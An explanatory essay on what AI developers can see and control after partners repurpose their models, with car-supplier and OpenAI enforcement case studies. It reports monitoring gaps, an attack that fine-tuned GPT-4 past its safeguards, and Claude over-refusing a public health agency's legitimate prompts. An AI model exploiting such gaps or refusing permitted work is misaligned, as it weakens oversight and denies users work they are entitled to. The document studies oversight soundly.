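# Should original developers monitor and intervene when partners repurpose their AI systems?

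## What the original developer can see and change after the handover

Companies that build large AI models (developers) supply them to thousands of other businesses (partners), which build them into their own products. Partners sometimes repurpose a model by retraining it, giving it tools or placing it in a new setting, and so put it to a use that the developer did not design, test or license it for. This raises the question of what the developer owes the people whom the new use may harm, including whether it should ask what its partners are doing, watch them, warn them, restrict them or cut them off.

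Suppose a developer licenses a language model to a partner that makes warehouse software. The licence covers drafting schedules. The end user is a company that runs a warehouse and bought the partner's product. Each evening the model proposes which pallets to move the next day, and a shift manager reads the draft before anyone acts on it. A year later the partner connects the same model to the controls of driverless forklifts, and it now decides, minute by minute, which forklift goes down which aisle. One afternoon a forklift turns into the loading bay and injures a delivery driver, a bystander who has no contract with any of these companies and has probably never heard of the developer.

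The model is the same one that drafted the schedules, but its use is riskier because it now has higher-stakes autonomy. It can send commands to a machine, and nobody reads each decision before a truck moves. Its mistakes used to produce a muddled timetable, but there are people on the floor where it now operates, so a mistake can break someone's leg.

A new setting can cause trouble even without the other two changes. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had Claude run a small vending business. After a poor first attempt, Anthropic improved the models and added a second AI system as "CEO", and the system performed much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

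### The forms of supply

What the developer could have known or done about the forklifts depends first on how it supplied the model. The table lists the ways of supplying a model, roughly from the most developer control to the least, though a fine-tuned model can fall almost anywhere in that range.

| Form of supply | What the developer can see | What it can change | Can it switch the model off? |
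|---|---|---|---|
| API: the partner's software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers | Requests and answers, but little of the system around them | The model, its safety filters and the limits on each account | Yes |
| Cloud marketplace, developer runs the model | Much the same as with an API | Much the same as with an API | Yes |
| Cloud marketplace, cloud company runs the model | At most anonymised statistics | The versions it delivers and the conditions it sets for access | Only through the cloud company |
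| Dedicated copy on a customer's closed network | Nothing directly | Only what the customer agrees to install | No |
| Fine-tuned model | Whatever the host allows, with less certainty about how the model behaves | The original model, and the filters if it is the host | Only if it is the host |
| Downloadable weights | Nothing, unless the partner tells it | Future versions | No |

An API (application programming interface) gives the developer the most control, since every request passes through its servers. Some customers have zero data retention, meaning the developer does not store their requests and outputs after answering them, which limits what it can investigate later. Even with full records, a request shows only a small piece of the partner's system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. A tool call is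 a single step in which a model runs code, queries a database or sends a message. The researchers had no reliable way to link separate requests into one session of work, so they judged each action in isolation. They could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, or whether a person later checked the output.

Their figures are reassuring on average. About 80% of the tool calls came from systems that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. But Claude did the classifying and sometimes detected a human where there was none, so the true share with human involvement is probably lower. The measured share also fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. The study left out any group of actions that too few customers performed, so a lone partner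 steering forklifts would not have appeared in it. A check of that partner's account might reveal a tool that accepts truck numbers and aisle coordinates, but probably not whether the trucks were real or simulated, or whether the warehouse had fitted them with an emergency stop.

A cloud marketplace is a catalogue through which a cloud company offers models from several developers. How much a developer can see there depends on who runs the model. When a developer delivers a model to Amazon Bedrock, the marketplace of Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS copies the software into accounts that only AWS operates. According to AWS's documentation, developers cannot access those accounts, so they cannot see the logs or customers' prompts and answers. AWS looks for abuse with its own automated filters, called classifiers. In the April 2026 version of its rules, AWS reserved the right to share anonymised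 classifier statistics with developers, but no content.

The developer can still set conditions. Anthropic requires that someone be able to review what customers do with two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS told customers that they had to let AWS share their data with Anthropic. Under AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now does the reviewing itself, shares no content with developers, and refuses requests from customers who have not agreed to the review. It keeps all traffic to these two models for up to 30 days, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets out, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. Anthropic can thus require AWS to review customer content that Anthropic never sees. Anthropic also decides which customers may have zero data retention for Claude.

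Microsoft Foundry, a rival marketplace, has both arrangements in one catalogue. Microsoft hosts the OpenAI models it sells there and promises that customers' prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI. But according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the Claude service, on Microsoft's infrastructure or its own, and can review content that its safety systems flag. The fact that a model is available through the cloud therefore reveals very little about what its developer can see.

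Some customers want a dedicated copy on a closed network that outsiders cannot reach. The best-documented case is Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users that the US Department of War (the Department of Defense) has used since March 2025. The details come from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the department, in which the US District Court for the Northern District of California listed them as undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the safeguard cannot affect what the model does. A usage policy in the contract also sets out what customers may use the model for, but the court described it as a "purely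 contractual limit". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the policy and cannot directly see how the department uses the model.

Anthropic also cannot turn the model off. Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that the company told a federal appeals court it had no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed its technology, though the Pentagon can test models before deployment. *When the court said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes sworn testimony from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, that the company cannot push an update without the Pentagon's knowledge and action. A forum post is weaker evidence than a court order, but the court also found it undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor access.

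Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. It can happen on the developer's servers, in a cloud or on the partner's own machines, so how much of the traffic the developer can see depends on where the model is hosted. In every case, the developer knows the model less well afterwards, because its own test results describe the version before the retraining. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets unintentionally weakened models' safeguards. It also describes a deliberate attack in which researchers used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions and got past the defences meant to prevent this. Fine-tuning is also cheap, typically costing less than 1% of the original training. A warehouse partner that retrained its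 model on old dispatch records might make the model less cautious, and neither company would find out unless one of them tested the result.

A partner that downloads a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, can run it on its own machines. The developer then has little control beyond its licence terms, and cannot filter requests or recall copies. Modified versions would also be hard to track. Williams and colleagues note that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently adapted from earlier ones. However, a partner that holds the weights may be better equipped to find and fix the risks of its own changes than one that has fine-tuned through an API.

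### The split in knowledge

No single company has all the knowledge needed to judge whether a use is safe, so better access to traffic would not settle the question. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) divides the supply chain into developers, deployers (who adapt the model, as partners do), users and recipients. Recipients experience the system's actions without having had any part in producing them, like the delivery driver in the loading bay. Developers know the limitations and failure modes of their models, but not how others will use them. Users best understand the use and what happens if the system fails, but they may be unaware of weaknesses found earlier in the chain. Deployers make the changes that matter most in practice, but are often smaller and less technically capable than developers.

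Suppose the developer's tests showed that the model mixes up locations when it tracks more than a dozen moving objects. This is a nuisance in a draft schedule, and the developer might reasonably have left it unfixed. The partner knows that aisle seven crosses a footpath, but it has never seen the test results. If the developer and the partner had both known both facts, they would have stopped the project or at least delayed it.

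Reed and colleagues suggest that companies do not pool such facts partly because they keep them confidential for commercial reasons, and sometimes because a company does not realise that it has created a risk. Other risks arise only when technologies from different companies interact. Similarly, Gardhouse and colleagues say that developers of models used in AI agents (systems that pursue a goal over many steps with limited supervision) cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only with a particular set of tools in a particular environment. A list of known failure modes, which EU law now obliges some original suppliers to hand over, would have helped with the dozen moving objects, but it would not cover failures that nobody has seen yet.

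The court record on Claude illustrates both the developer's knowledge of its model and the limits of its knowledge about users' settings. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended limits on military use by pointing to the company's "understanding of how these particular models behave", and added that it was not second-guessing the department's expertise in its own operations. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts because the safeguards had been designed for the general public, without this legitimate use in mind. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with third-party partners and the government to adapt the model's use to the agency's mission.

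### Instruments and rungs of intervention

The original developer has four tools for dealing with repurposing. The most common is enforcing the usage policy. The developer writes limits into the contract and acts when it learns of a breach. This takes little effort unless someone has to look for breaches.

Partner vetting means checking who a partner is and what it plans to do before giving it access or widening that access. It can work even when the developer will see nothing afterwards. But it can catch only plans that exist at the time of the check. The warehouse partner would have passed because it was selling scheduling software when it signed.

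Under component-supplier liability, which comes from product liability law, an injured person can sometimes claim damages from the maker of a part that someone else built into a finished product. The claim comes after the harm, though the prospect of paying damages may make a developer more careful beforehand.

Content monitoring means having software or people inspect what partners and their users send to the model and receive from it. This is the method most likely to reveal the forklifts while they are running, but it also exposes the partner's business, and whatever its users type, to an outsider.

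If any of these brings a worrying use to light, the developer can intervene with increasing force:

1. **Question.** It asks the partner what the system does and who supervises it.
2. **Warning.** It tells the partner that the use breaks the contract or goes beyond what the developer has tested.
3. **Technical restriction.** It blocks some requests, limits their volume or withholds certain features.
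4. **Suspension.** It stops access until the partner has dealt with the problem.
5. **Termination.** It ends the contract and the access for good.

Cloud companies can escalate in the same way. AWS may email a customer to ask about its use of Bedrock if AWS's detection systems find a possible violation. It may suspend access if the customer has broken the terms or does not reply.

How much a developer can intervene depends on how it supplied the system. Over an API, it can take all five steps in an afternoon. If the system runs on a closed network, the developer can ask, warn and decline to supply the next version, but the installed copy keeps running. If the weights were downloaded, it may not even know whom to ask. Even when the developer can shut the system off, doing so can be dangerous. A forklift that loses its model halfway through a lift might stop safely or drop its load, and the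 partner is far more likely than the developer to know which.

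## Mobileye and Tesla, Volvo and Uber: driver-assistance suppliers and automated driving

Carmakers and their suppliers faced these choices before AI developers did. Driver-assistance technology helps a human driver to steer, brake or keep a safe distance. Mobileye supplied it to Tesla, and Volvo supplied it to Uber. Both partners wanted more automation, and both cases led to a fatal crash. Mobileye objected to Tesla's design and eventually left the partnership. Volvo gave Uber the access it needed to switch off Volvo's emergency braking. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, examined both crashes. The technical facts are therefore much better established than the companies' accounts of their dealings with each other.

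### Mobileye's chip in Tesla's Autopilot

Mobileye is an Israeli company that makes camera-based systems for detecting hazards on the road. In 2016 it supplied 27 carmakers and had about 70% of the market, according to Reuters' *Mobileye Says It and Tesla Are Never Ever Getting Back Together* (2016). Its EyeQ3 chip analysed the camera images in Tesla's cars. Mobileye also made automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a crash is imminent. In a statement reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system*, Mobileye said it had designed that generation of braking only for rear-end collisions, not for vehicles crossing the road ahead. It planned to start detecting vehicles that turn across the car's path in 2018.

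Tesla made the chip one part of Autopilot, which combined automatic steering within a lane with cruise control that kept its distance from the car in front. Engineers class this as Level 2 automation, in which the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla said it had designed Autopilot in-house from dozens of its own and other companies' components. In January 2016 it added its own braking logic, which applied the brakes if the camera detected something blocking the road and the radar confirmed it. Tesla was already using the camera data for a job that Mobileye's own braking did not do.

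Mobileye objected mainly to letting drivers take their hands off the wheel. According to its press release, reprinted in full in Electrek's *Mobileye responds to the Tesla Autopilot drama again, only partly refutes claims* (2016), Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, raised the matter with Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, in May 2015. Mobileye said Musk confirmed after a meeting that drivers would have to keep their hands on the wheel, but that Tesla launched Autopilot late that year with a hands-free mode. Mobileye gave much the same account in a securities filing. However, Reuters said in *Mobileye Says It Warned Tesla Against Enabling ‘Hands-Free’ Driving* (2016) that it could not verify that the exchanges had taken place, and that Mobileye declined to provide more evidence.

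Anyone could learn from public sources how people were using Autopilot. Soon after the launch, drivers posted YouTube videos of themselves driving hands-free, and Musk expressed concern about people doing "crazy things".

### The crash near Williston

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling on Autopilot at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reports no sign that the car had detected the truck. The car gave no warning and did not brake. The driver did nothing either, although he and the truck driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and react.

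The failure to detect a crossing truck was industry-wide. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers about their emergency braking systems. None had designed them to prevent this type of collision in any car up to the 2016 model year. NHTSA closed its investigation, which covered 43,781 Teslas, without finding a defect.

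The NTSB was more critical of where and how Tesla let people use Autopilot. The owner's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on roads with entry and exit ramps, and only while fully attentive. Neither of the main roads the driver took that day was this kind of road, but Autopilot worked on both. The NTSB distinguished between hard constraints, which the software enforces, and soft constraints, which are warnings and instructions. Autopilot would not start unless the driver had fastened the seat belt, but Tesla left the choice of road to the driver. An AI developer also relies on a soft constraint when it puts a limit in its usage policy instead of building it into the product.

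Autopilot measured the force of drivers' hands on the steering wheel to check whether they were paying attention. Above 45 mph, it waited between one and five minutes before showing a warning, and touching the wheel restarted the sequence. On the final trip, it was active for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. The driver received seven visual warnings, six of which progressed to a chime. A United Nations regulation due to take effect in 2018 required lane-keeping systems to warn drivers after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and to shut down after a minute.

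According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. Tesla's design contributed by letting him disengage for long periods and use Autopilot in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. This is close to what Mobileye says it told Tesla a year earlier. Still, making the driver hold the wheel might not have saved him. The NTSB considered steering-wheel force a poor measure of attention, since a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

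### Two accounts of the split

On 26 July 2016 Mobileye announced that its work with Tesla would not extend beyond the EyeQ3. In an earnings call quoted by Invest Shift (2016), an investment blog, Mobileye said that its reputation was at stake. It also said that more advanced automation required closer partnerships than carmakers usually have with suppliers, and that it had just formed one with BMW and Intel. But Globes reported that Shashua also told analysts "we simply decided where we wanted to put our resources". Tesla said Mobileye had been unable to keep up with changes to Tesla's products, and Musk called the split inevitable.

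Shashua was much blunter in September, when he told Reuters that Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety". He said Autopilot was a driver-assistance system and could not safely handle every crash situation. He also objected that Tesla boasted about Autopilot while cautioning drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Tesla replied that it had never described Autopilot as autonomous and had continuously reminded drivers of their responsibilities.

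The next day, Tesla accused Mobileye of acting from commercial motives. In Reuters' *Tesla Responds in Spat With Former Partner Mobileye* (2016), a Tesla spokeswoman said that Mobileye had learned that Tesla planned to use its own vision system, and had tried to force Tesla to stop developing it, pay more and use Mobileye's products in future cars. She said that when Tesla refused, Mobileye ended its support for future cars and made this look like a decision about safety.

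Mobileye denied this. It said it knew little about Tesla's vision project, and that it had left because of how Tesla responded to the Williston crash, blaming first the camera and then the radar. But as Electrek pointed out, Mobileye did not address the claim that it had threatened to stop supplying chips for the existing Autopilot.

Both accounts could be partly true. Mobileye expected only about 1% of its 2016 revenue to come from Tesla, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Mobileye Is Parting Ways With Tesla* (2016). Losing that revenue would have hurt it much less than Tesla's crashes damaging its reputation with 26 other carmakers, so safety and financial concerns would both have led it to leave. If Mobileye did warn Tesla in May 2015, its worries were genuine and came long before the public row, though they may not have been why it left. Publishing the original warnings would have helped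 outsiders judge. Any AI developer that cuts off a partner that has its own competing product should expect the same suspicion.

### Volvo's emergency braking in Uber's test cars

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing its own self-driving system on public roads in modified Volvo XC90s. Volvo had equipped these cars with City Safety, which detects vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

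The NTSB found that Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking, in case of a false alarm. If the system could no longer prevent a collision after the pause, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, but would not brake hard to soften the impact. The safety operator behind the wheel had been streaming a television show on a phone, and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

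City Safety was off at the time. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that Volvo had given Uber access to its systems so that Volvo's systems would switch off automatically whenever Uber's took control. The companies said that their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. These concerns were reasonable, because a supplier's safeguard can create a new hazard if it stays on and conflicts with the partner's system.

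After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, changing her walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. City Safety would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because it slowed down enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Uber's system recognised the emergency only about 0.2 seconds after City Safety would have started braking, but it did not brake at that point.

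Volvo had an interest in this result, and its model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. When the simulated braking began, the car was also travelling at just over 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian. But a physical test supports the simulations. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, drove an XC90 of the same model year at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. City Safety would therefore probably have saved Herzberg's life, or at least made the impact much less severe.

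The NTSB concluded that Uber had increased the risk by switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing their functions. In some respects Uber's system was worse at avoiding collisions than Volvo's. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of safety operators in each car from two to one, and that its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

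When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking on. It had changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command would take priority. Uber had also improved its software, which in a simulation of the crash started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

### What the suppliers knew and could have done

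In the warehouse example, the developer and the partner each lacked a fact that the other had. Mobileye and Tesla, by contrast, both knew that Tesla planned to allow hands-free driving, and by Tesla's account in Electrek, they had been working together on Autopilot for three years. Engineers also knew the limits of emergency braking. But the NTSB observed that designers of partly automated systems may understand the systems' limits while drivers do not. Sharing information between companies would not have prevented this crash, because the driver was the one who most needed to understand the risk.

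Mobileye's best opportunity to intervene was probably in 2015, before Tesla launched Autopilot. It could have refused to supply chips unless the contract required Tesla to keep drivers' hands on the wheel. In its public account, Mobileye mentions an assurance from Musk but no contract term. Once Tesla had launched the hands-free mode, Mobileye could have told regulators or the public, but it did not publish its detailed criticisms until September 2016, four months after the driver's death and 16 months after the private warning it describes. It says it spent part of that time trying to gain more control over the project.

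Mobileye could not have fixed the problem alone, because Tesla decided when the car warned its driver, and it also controlled the data on how people drove. Even federal investigators needed Tesla's software to read the data from the Williston car.

Volvo was in a stronger position because Uber needed its help to switch City Safety off smoothly. Volvo knew that City Safety's braking would be inactive on public roads. It may not have known that Uber's system would not brake hard to soften a crash, or that Uber would later remove the second operator. But it could have asked how Uber planned to replace the lost protection, and made access conditional on the answer. It could have required Uber's system to perform at least as well as City Safety in standard pedestrian tests, or insisted on two operators until it did. The companies could also have fixed the radar and braking conflicts before testing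 on public roads. They did so within nine months of the crash, though the new tests were much easier because they took place at no more than 25 mph.

Volvo's situation resembles that of an AI developer whose partner wants to turn off a safety filter because it interferes with the partner's own filter. The developer may not know what else the partner is building, but it knows what its filter does and can ask what will replace it.

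After the Tempe crash, the NTSB addressed its recommendations to Uber, the state of Arizona, NHTSA and an association of state vehicle authorities, but not to Volvo. After Williston, it addressed carmakers and the government, but not Mobileye. In both cases, it sought changes from the companies that put the complete system on the road and from their regulators. This suggests that investigators thought those companies and regulators could do the most to improve safety. It does not settle what responsibilities the suppliers had, which in court would depend partly on component-supplier law.

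### Whether withdrawal made anyone safer

Mobileye's departure did little for people who already drove Teslas. Mobileye kept shipping the EyeQ3 and supporting the existing version of Autopilot, which it would soon criticise in public. It had good reason to continue, because cutting off support could have deprived drivers of an upgrade it was preparing that would improve crash avoidance and steering without new hardware.

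Tesla made Autopilot stricter that September. If drivers ignored repeated warnings, it switched off automatic steering for an hour or until they restarted the car. But Musk announced the changes three days before Shashua's interview, when Tesla was already under pressure from the fatal crash and a federal investigation. Mobileye's decision to leave in July may have added to that pressure, though there is no direct evidence that it did. The changes were modest. Drivers going above 45 mph on roads Tesla considered suitable could still go two or three minutes without touching the wheel before the first warning. The NTSB noted a year later that Autopilot still worked on any road with adequate lane markings.

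Tesla replaced Mobileye in later cars. A source inside Tesla had told Fortune (2016) in July that the company planned to use its own camera software. Associated Press' *Software co.: We warned Tesla about hands-free Autopilot use* (2016) reports that the September update already relied more on radar and less on cameras. With about 70% of the market, Mobileye was probably the supplier best placed to force a carmaker to change course by leaving, but Tesla had already been working on an alternative.

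Tesla's own system did not solve the problem that had killed the driver near Williston. On 1 March 2019, a 2018 Tesla Model 3 using partial automation drove under a truck's trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the driver. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that the impact again sheared off the car's roof. One crash cannot show that the new system was more dangerous than Mobileye's would have been. But Mobileye had planned to introduce detection of vehicles turning across a car's path in 2018, which might have benefited Tesla's drivers if the companies had stayed together. The split also ended whatever influence Mobileye still had over the design.

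The main argument against relying on withdrawal is that it may change who supplies the part without changing how the partner uses it. A supplier that stays can achieve more, as Volvo did when it later worked with Uber to get both braking systems working in the same car, but it took a death and the suspension of Uber's tests in Arizona to bring about that change. A supplier that stays without securing any changes keeps helping to build something it considers unsafe, and its partner may take its objections less seriously if it never acts on them.

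A supplier's threat to withdraw is probably most effective before a product launches, when the partner still needs the part and has no replacement ready. If Mobileye had threatened to withdraw in the summer of 2015, Tesla might have had to choose between requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and delaying Autopilot. By the following summer, Autopilot was already on the road and Tesla was preparing to do without Mobileye.

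## OpenAI's cut-offs: a talking toy, a motorised rifle and the coding tool Cursor

On paper, AI developers are in a stronger position than Mobileye was with Tesla, because they can cut off API access when a business customer breaks the usage policy. OpenAI has cut off a toy maker and an engineer who had automated a rifle. In 2026 it announced that it would also cut off Cursor, a coding tool that Elon Musk's SpaceX had just bought. The toy and the rifle were obvious hazards, but it was much harder to tell whether OpenAI was enforcing its rules against Cursor or hurting a rival.

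### How a usage policy binds a partner and its customers

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard services agreement makes the usage policy part of the contract. The partner promises not to break OpenAI's policies and not to let its end users break them. It takes responsibility for everything that happens under its account, including what people do through its product. It also has to judge whether the model's answers are accurate and suitable for its purpose. If someone sues OpenAI over the partner's product, the partner has to cover the damages and legal fees. If the warehouse partner had signed this agreement, it would have had to pay for any claim the injured delivery driver won against OpenAI, assuming it had the money.

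Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its models, whether directly, through a cloud company or through another business's product. A shift manager who types a question into warehouse software built on one of them is therefore subject to a policy she has probably never seen. Anthropic can agree on different limits with some government customers.

Both companies reserve the right to act but don't promise to. OpenAI "may" suspend a customer that breaks its policies, and Anthropic "may" warn a customer or slow down, limit, suspend or terminate its access. A developer that learns of a dangerous use and does nothing has not broken its own policy. The delivery driver is not a party to the contract either, so any duty to intervene on the driver's behalf would have to come from elsewhere, such as liability law or regulation.

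### What the policies demand of autonomous systems

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, ban the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". High-stakes actions materially affect a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or similar interests. The examples of sensitive areas include medicine, employment, critical infrastructure and the safety components of products. Warehouses are not among them, but the list is only illustrative, and a forklift driving among people plainly affects their safety. A bigger difficulty is that OpenAI does not define human review, so a manager who approves 200 forklift movements with one click has arguably reviewed them.

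Anthropic has more specific rules for machines. They apply when hardware acts on the model's output without human approval and could hurt someone, for example by moving through a space where people may be present or by dropping a load. Anthropic then requires three things:

- A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time.
- The equipment, or a controller that works independently of the model, must enforce any limits needed for safety, such as a maximum speed or a permitted area.
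- The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if that person intervenes or if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service.

The rules don't cover the warehouse partner's original schedules, because a qualified person reads the plan before anyone carries it out, but they do cover its driverless forklifts. Requiring independent limits is like leaving Volvo's emergency braking on while Uber's software drives. The rule about lost connections also makes intervention safer, because cutting off a partner is less likely to cause an accident if its forklifts are already built to stop safely without the model.

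These rules are very new. ConductAtlas' analysis, *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, gives the policy's effective date as 12 November 2026. Anthropic's requirements for high-risk uses were narrower in 2025. According to its *Usage Policy Update*, they applied only when consumers would see the model's outputs, not to dealings between businesses. They would probably not have covered a forklift system that one company sold to another.

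All of these requirements are soft constraints, like the road restrictions in Tesla's manual, and API traffic may not reveal whether a partner has met them. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* lists mostly online breaches, such as phishing, manipulating polls and creating accounts to evade detection, which may be detectable from the requests themselves. But a request to move truck 14 to aisle seven looks the same whether or not the partner has followed the safety rules.

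### From the first signal to an appeal

Enforcement starts with a sign that something may be wrong, which can come from the developer's automated monitoring, a user's complaint, or a journalist or researcher who has tried the partner's product. OpenAI used to get information from the partners themselves. According to the changelog to its usage policies, partners needed OpenAI's approval for their applications until October 2022 and still had to register them until November 2022. OpenAI then replaced registration with a mixture of automated and manual monitoring. This made it easier to build products on its models, but OpenAI had to find out for itself what most of its partners were making. It still requires prior approval for a few uses, including national security work and services that resell direct access to its models.

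Next, a reviewer has to decide whether the signal reflects a real breach. Anthropic tells customers that an output blocked by its safeguards does not by itself mean they have violated the policy. The same violent passage might come from a novelist's writing tool or a children's toy, so the reviewer needs to know which product generated it.

Under OpenAI's standard agreement, the next step depends on who broke the rules. If it was one of the partner's end users, OpenAI may ask the partner to suspend that person, and can suspend them itself if the partner does not act promptly. If it was the partner, OpenAI may limit or suspend the partner's access. OpenAI agrees to make reasonable efforts to warn the partner first, but it can skip the warning where necessary. It also agrees to help restore access promptly once it has verified that the partner has fixed the problem.

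Ending the contract for a breach takes longer. The breach must be material, and the partner has 30 days after written notice to fix it. So in an emergency, OpenAI would suspend a partner first and decide later whether to end the contract.

The appeal stage is the least developed. OpenAI invites customers to appeal if they think it has made a mistake, and says it will "work to make things right". Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* tells people to log in with the banned account and fill in a form. It asks for patience but sets no deadline for a reply. A business whose product has stopped working for all its customers may be less able to wait than a person who has lost a chatbot account, and may not survive the delay.

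The number of bans makes careful review difficult. In the January and July 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*, Anthropic reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. The second figure is almost eight times the first and averages about 63,000 bans a day. No company could give that many cases the attention that a dispute with a major partner needs, so it has to reserve fuller procedures for cases in which many other people depend on the account. Readers can learn almost nothing about repurposing from these totals, because they do not separate businesses from individuals and they include people banned for opening accounts in countries Anthropic does not serve.

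### The bear and the rifle

In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG reported on its tests of FoloToy's talking teddy bear, which ran on an OpenAI model. The bear discussed dangerous objects and sexual topics unsuitable for children. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, and the bear later returned to the market.

FoloToy created the problem by putting a model built for general use in front of small children. It did not need to retrain the model, and the bear had no tools that could injure anyone. OpenAI's current policy prohibits exposing minors to sexual or graphically violent content, and its October 2026 revision clarified the protections for children and teenagers. A rule about human review would have helped little because nobody can check each sentence before a toy speaks it, so the safeguards had to be in the model or in the toy maker's software.

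Outsiders noticed the problem first, by buying the toy and talking to it, without any access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could have done the same, and testing products that partners sell to the public would expose far fewer private conversations than reading the partners' traffic. But OpenAI would have needed to know that the bear existed, and it gave up that kind of information when it stopped registering applications.

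OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing" of its services. The ban presumably targets people who probe its models for weaknesses, but read literally, it might also cover a consumer group that tests a toy by asking it provocative questions. A developer that relies on outsiders to find problems in its partners' products should make clear that it welcomes such tests.

In January 2025, videos posted online showed a motorised rifle that an engineer had connected to OpenAI's voice interface. The rifle moved and fired in response to his spoken commands. OpenAI cut off his access. It told reporters that it had identified the violation itself and had told him to stop before they asked about it.

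This would mean that OpenAI noticed the rifle before reporters contacted the company. But the engineer had already shown the rifle to the public, so OpenAI may have found out from the videos. Its statement does not establish that it detected him by monitoring his requests. Someone who built the same device in secret would have been harder to catch, particularly if the requests contained only directions and angles.

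The rifle also shows a gap in rules that require human supervision. A person gave it every order, so the engineer could have argued that a human was in control. OpenAI did not need to settle that question, because it bans using its services to develop or use weapons. An outright ban is easier to enforce than a supervision rule because the developer only has to establish what the partner built.

In both cases, OpenAI could act quickly because it ran the model. But a toy maker or an engineer can connect the same hardware to another company's model, or download one. OpenAI's standard agreement partly addresses this. After suspending a customer over abusive content, OpenAI may share information about that content where reasonably necessary to protect others from harm, so it could warn another developer or a regulator.

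### Cursor's new owner

Cursor is an AI code editor that lets programmers choose among models from several developers. OpenAI had supplied it with models for nearly four years when SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy it for $60 billion. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, so Cursor became part of a direct competitor of OpenAI when the purchase closed on 14 August.

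Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. Existing models would stay available until then, but Cursor would not get OpenAI's next model, Astra. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it "cannot be confident" that SpaceX would keep to its terms, and gave two reasons. After Musk's takeover, Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI. Musk had also admitted under oath earlier in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The violation was distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another.

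OpenAI said it acted when it did because its contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel only for a limited period after a change of ownership. If it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, it would have lost this right and would presumably have had to prove a breach to end the contract. It also said that more capable models brought "a new level of accountability" for how customers used them.

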